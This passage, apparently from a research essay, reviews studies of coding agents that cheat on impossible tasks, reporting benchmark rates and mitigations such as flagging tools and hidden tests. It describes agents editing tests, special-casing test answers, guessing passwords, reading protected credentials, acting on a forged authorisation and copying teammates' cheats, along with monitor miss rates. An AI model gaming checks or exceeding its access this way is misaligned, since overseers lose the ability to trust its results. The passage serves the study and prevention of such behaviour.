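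A language model wrote these changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any changed tests that still passed with the original repair or with no repair. The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* reports cheating rates on the one-off SWE-bench tasks of 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, so the rate depends heavily on the setting. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. The OpenAI models also wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, and code that counted calls from the tests or returned special answers for the test cases.

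Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions.

| Change | Models and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| One submission instead of up to ten | Average of all models, conflicting SWE-bench | 38% | 33% |
| Option to flag the task for a human | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
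| Option to flag the task for a human | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

Allowing more submissions raised honest success on the normal tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating by five percentage points. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but reduced honest success. Making the tests read-only preserved honest success and prevented edits to them, but not the other ways of cheating.

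Flagging a task ended the run immediately. That left less time to cheat, but limiting submissions had only a small effect, which suggests that shorter runs explain little of the drop in cheating. The agents already had an instruction to stop when a test was wrong, but without the option to flag, the system kept returning failed work for another attempt. Being able to stop therefore seems to matter more than being told to, at least for the OpenAI models. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

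Instructions alone also did little in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A prompt asking for valid work cut reward hacking by 6.2 percentage points, from a rate above 50%.

### Newer models on the same kind of task

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are all old now, and newer ones do better. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None edited a protected test in any of the 46 ordinary episodes. This doesn't rule out other cheating, since an agent could leave the tests alone and still write special answers for them.

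The wording of the instructions determined how Fable ended its work. Under strict wording that declared the tests frozen, it reported the problem to a human in all 13 ordinary episodes. Under the wording from *ImpossibleBench*, which tells the agent to stop, it reported the problem in none of seven episodes, although it had the same option. An operator who wants a report should therefore ask for one.

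Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that a single sentence can make an agent cheat much more often. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone on problems with a faulty test, and 44% of the time (30 of 68 cases) when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents cheated 14% of the time when they could see that six teammates had failed without cheating, and never when the record was empty. This is some evidence that failure itself encourages cheating, and a stalled agent's record is also full of failures. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

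### What an exit costs

An exit lets agents stop when they are stuck, but they may also use it on tasks they could have solved. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by adding faults, such as a read-only source folder, to 102 solvable software repairs. For each fault, the paper defined the evidence an agent needs before it can know it is stuck. For a missing package, for example, the agent must have seen an import error and tried and failed to install the package.

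Agents had 80 steps and usually found the evidence within eight. When only outside help could fix the fault, 98.6% of runs found the evidence, but a third continued until they ran out of steps. Some guessed passwords, read protected credentials or disabled tests. Every such request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

Adding a tool for handing the task to a human cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request from 3.89% to 0.68%. It also led to a few handoffs on tasks where a retry would have worked. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, and a monitor that prompted it to review its remaining work was more effective.

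*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also found that agents give up too early less often than they fail to recognize an impossible task. Its agents recognized only 32 of 360 unsolvable episodes, but wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 solvable ones. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents that failed to notice a task was impossible used two to five times as many tokens as those that stopped early.

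Even if an agent rarely gives up on solvable tasks, it can produce many false reports when most tasks are solvable. Suppose 5% of tasks are impossible, and the agent reports 90% of those and 2% of the solvable ones as impossible. In 1,000 tasks, it makes 45 correct reports and 19 false ones, and someone has to review all 64.

Rewarding an agent for giving up during training could also make it give up too often. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns nothing, and giving up earns 0.3. An agent maximizing its reward will give up whenever its chance of success is below 30%, including on tasks it would solve one time in four. The models that learned to drown behaved similarly, because drowning ended the episode sooner. Training can avoid this by rewarding a report of being stuck only when a check confirms it.

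### When to ask

Asking is better than stopping when a person can supply something the optimizer lacks, such as a missing requirement or the authority to change a limit. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognize when to ask. They removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 database and programming tasks. The agents could ask questions, but got an answer only if the question concerned a missing fact.

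Given all the facts, four models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 1% to 39%. The test is deliberately harsh, because one missed fact makes the task impossible. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four missing facts finds them all only 13% of the time. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact rates are out of date.

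The researchers score an agent on both the share of its questions that are relevant (precision) and the share of missing facts it obtains (recall):

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to obtain four of five facts has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives a combined score of 14.5%. After training with a reward based on this score, a 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not seen in training. Agents can therefore learn when to ask. A cautious imitator can also ask for help where its models disagree.

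A useful request gives the person enough information to make a decision. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agent is supposed to use the handoff tool to report the obstacle, the evidence, what it has tried, the help it needs and when work can resume. Nearly all the resulting reports included the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and checks.

The answer also has to come through a channel that nobody can fake. One of Zhang's conditions included a forged message that someone had authorized edits to the protected tests. GPT-5.6 Sol then edited them in two of seven episodes with unrestricted tools.

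### An illustration: three stalls under two rules

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the true gain from a training run follows the 2022 law for reinforcement learning, with a = 1 and b = 0.6:

true gain = d(1 − 0.6 ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The gain peaks at about 3.8 nats, but nobody running the training knows this.

The first operator sets a total allowance of 4 nats and starts with a limit of 2. Each escalation can use half of what remains, and the held-out evaluation can detect a change of 0.02. The second operator starts with the same limit but doubles it at every stall and watches only the proxy reward. In both runs, the policy has moved 1 nat when it first stalls, and afterwards it moves as far as its limit allows.

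| Stage | Fixed allowance: response | KL (nats) | True gain | Doubling: KL (nats) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first stall | – | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| After the first stall | More samples, same limit | 2 | 1.12 | 4 | 1.17 |
| After the second stall | Limit raised by 1 | 3 | 1.16 | 8 | 1.06 |
| After the third stall | Limit raised by 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.17 | 16 | 0.67 |

At the first stall, the first operator finds that most groups of attempts fail, so the operator draws more samples without raising the limit. At the second stall, entropy has collapsed and pass@k has fallen below the starting model's, so the operator restores some randomness and raises the limit. The evaluation confirms the improvement. At the third stall, the diagnosis is the same, but the gain of 0.007 is too small to detect. The operator goes back to the policy at 3 nats, stops, and reports that 0.5 nats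 of the allowance remain unused.

Doubling is ahead after the first stall and far behind after the third. A fourth doubling, to 32 nats, would leave the policy worse than it was when training began. Part of the difference comes from the diagnosis. If the second operator had also handled the first stall with more samples, the run would have ended at 8 nats with a gain of 1.06.

The evaluation matters even more. With the same evaluation, the second operator would have noticed the drop at 8 nats, gone back to 4 and finished with 1.17. The allowance is most useful against harm that the evaluation misses. Even so, a KL limit of 3.5 nats lets the probability of a high-scoring disaster rise from one in a million to 30%, compared with 100% at 16 nats. The first operator therefore also needs a cap on probability ratios.

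The fixed allowance can also forgo a lot of true gain. With a better proxy, where b is 0.3, the true gain is 1.52 at 3.5 nats and 2.34 at 16, so doubling does much better. But the evaluation would then show a clear improvement after every escalation, and the first operator could use those results to ask whoever set the allowance for a larger one. That person would be deciding on evidence of real improvement, whereas the doubling rule requires only a stall.

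### Signs that an escalation has gone wrong

Several signs should make an operator pause a run, even if some of the allowance remains:

- The proxy reward rises while the held-out measure stays flat or falls.
- The score suddenly passes the best honest result that anyone thought possible.
- The agent passes an impossible task. An operator can mix some of these into the run. If the agent cheats on 5% of them, 60 such tasks have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.
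- The agent starts working on the tests, the scorer, its credentials or its monitor instead of the task.
- The agent keeps retrying a blocked action, or tries the same thing in a different form.
- The total divergence from the original policy is larger than the recorded escalations allow, perhaps because someone reset the reference.
- The agent stops reporting tasks that it used to report as impossible.
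- The agent gives a plausible excuse for a result that contradicts the specification. In *ImpossibleBench*, Opus 4.1 justified one cheat as "backward compatibility", and the model checking its work accepted this.

Automated checks will miss some cheating. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. These misses are a reason to review whole trajectories and have a person read the most surprising successes.

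After a bad escalation, the operator should return to the last policy that passed the evaluation and count the failed attempt against the allowance. Rejecting bad work is not enough if agents can still see it. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the shared record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. It is therefore safer to restart with a new agent and remove the exploit from anything it will read.
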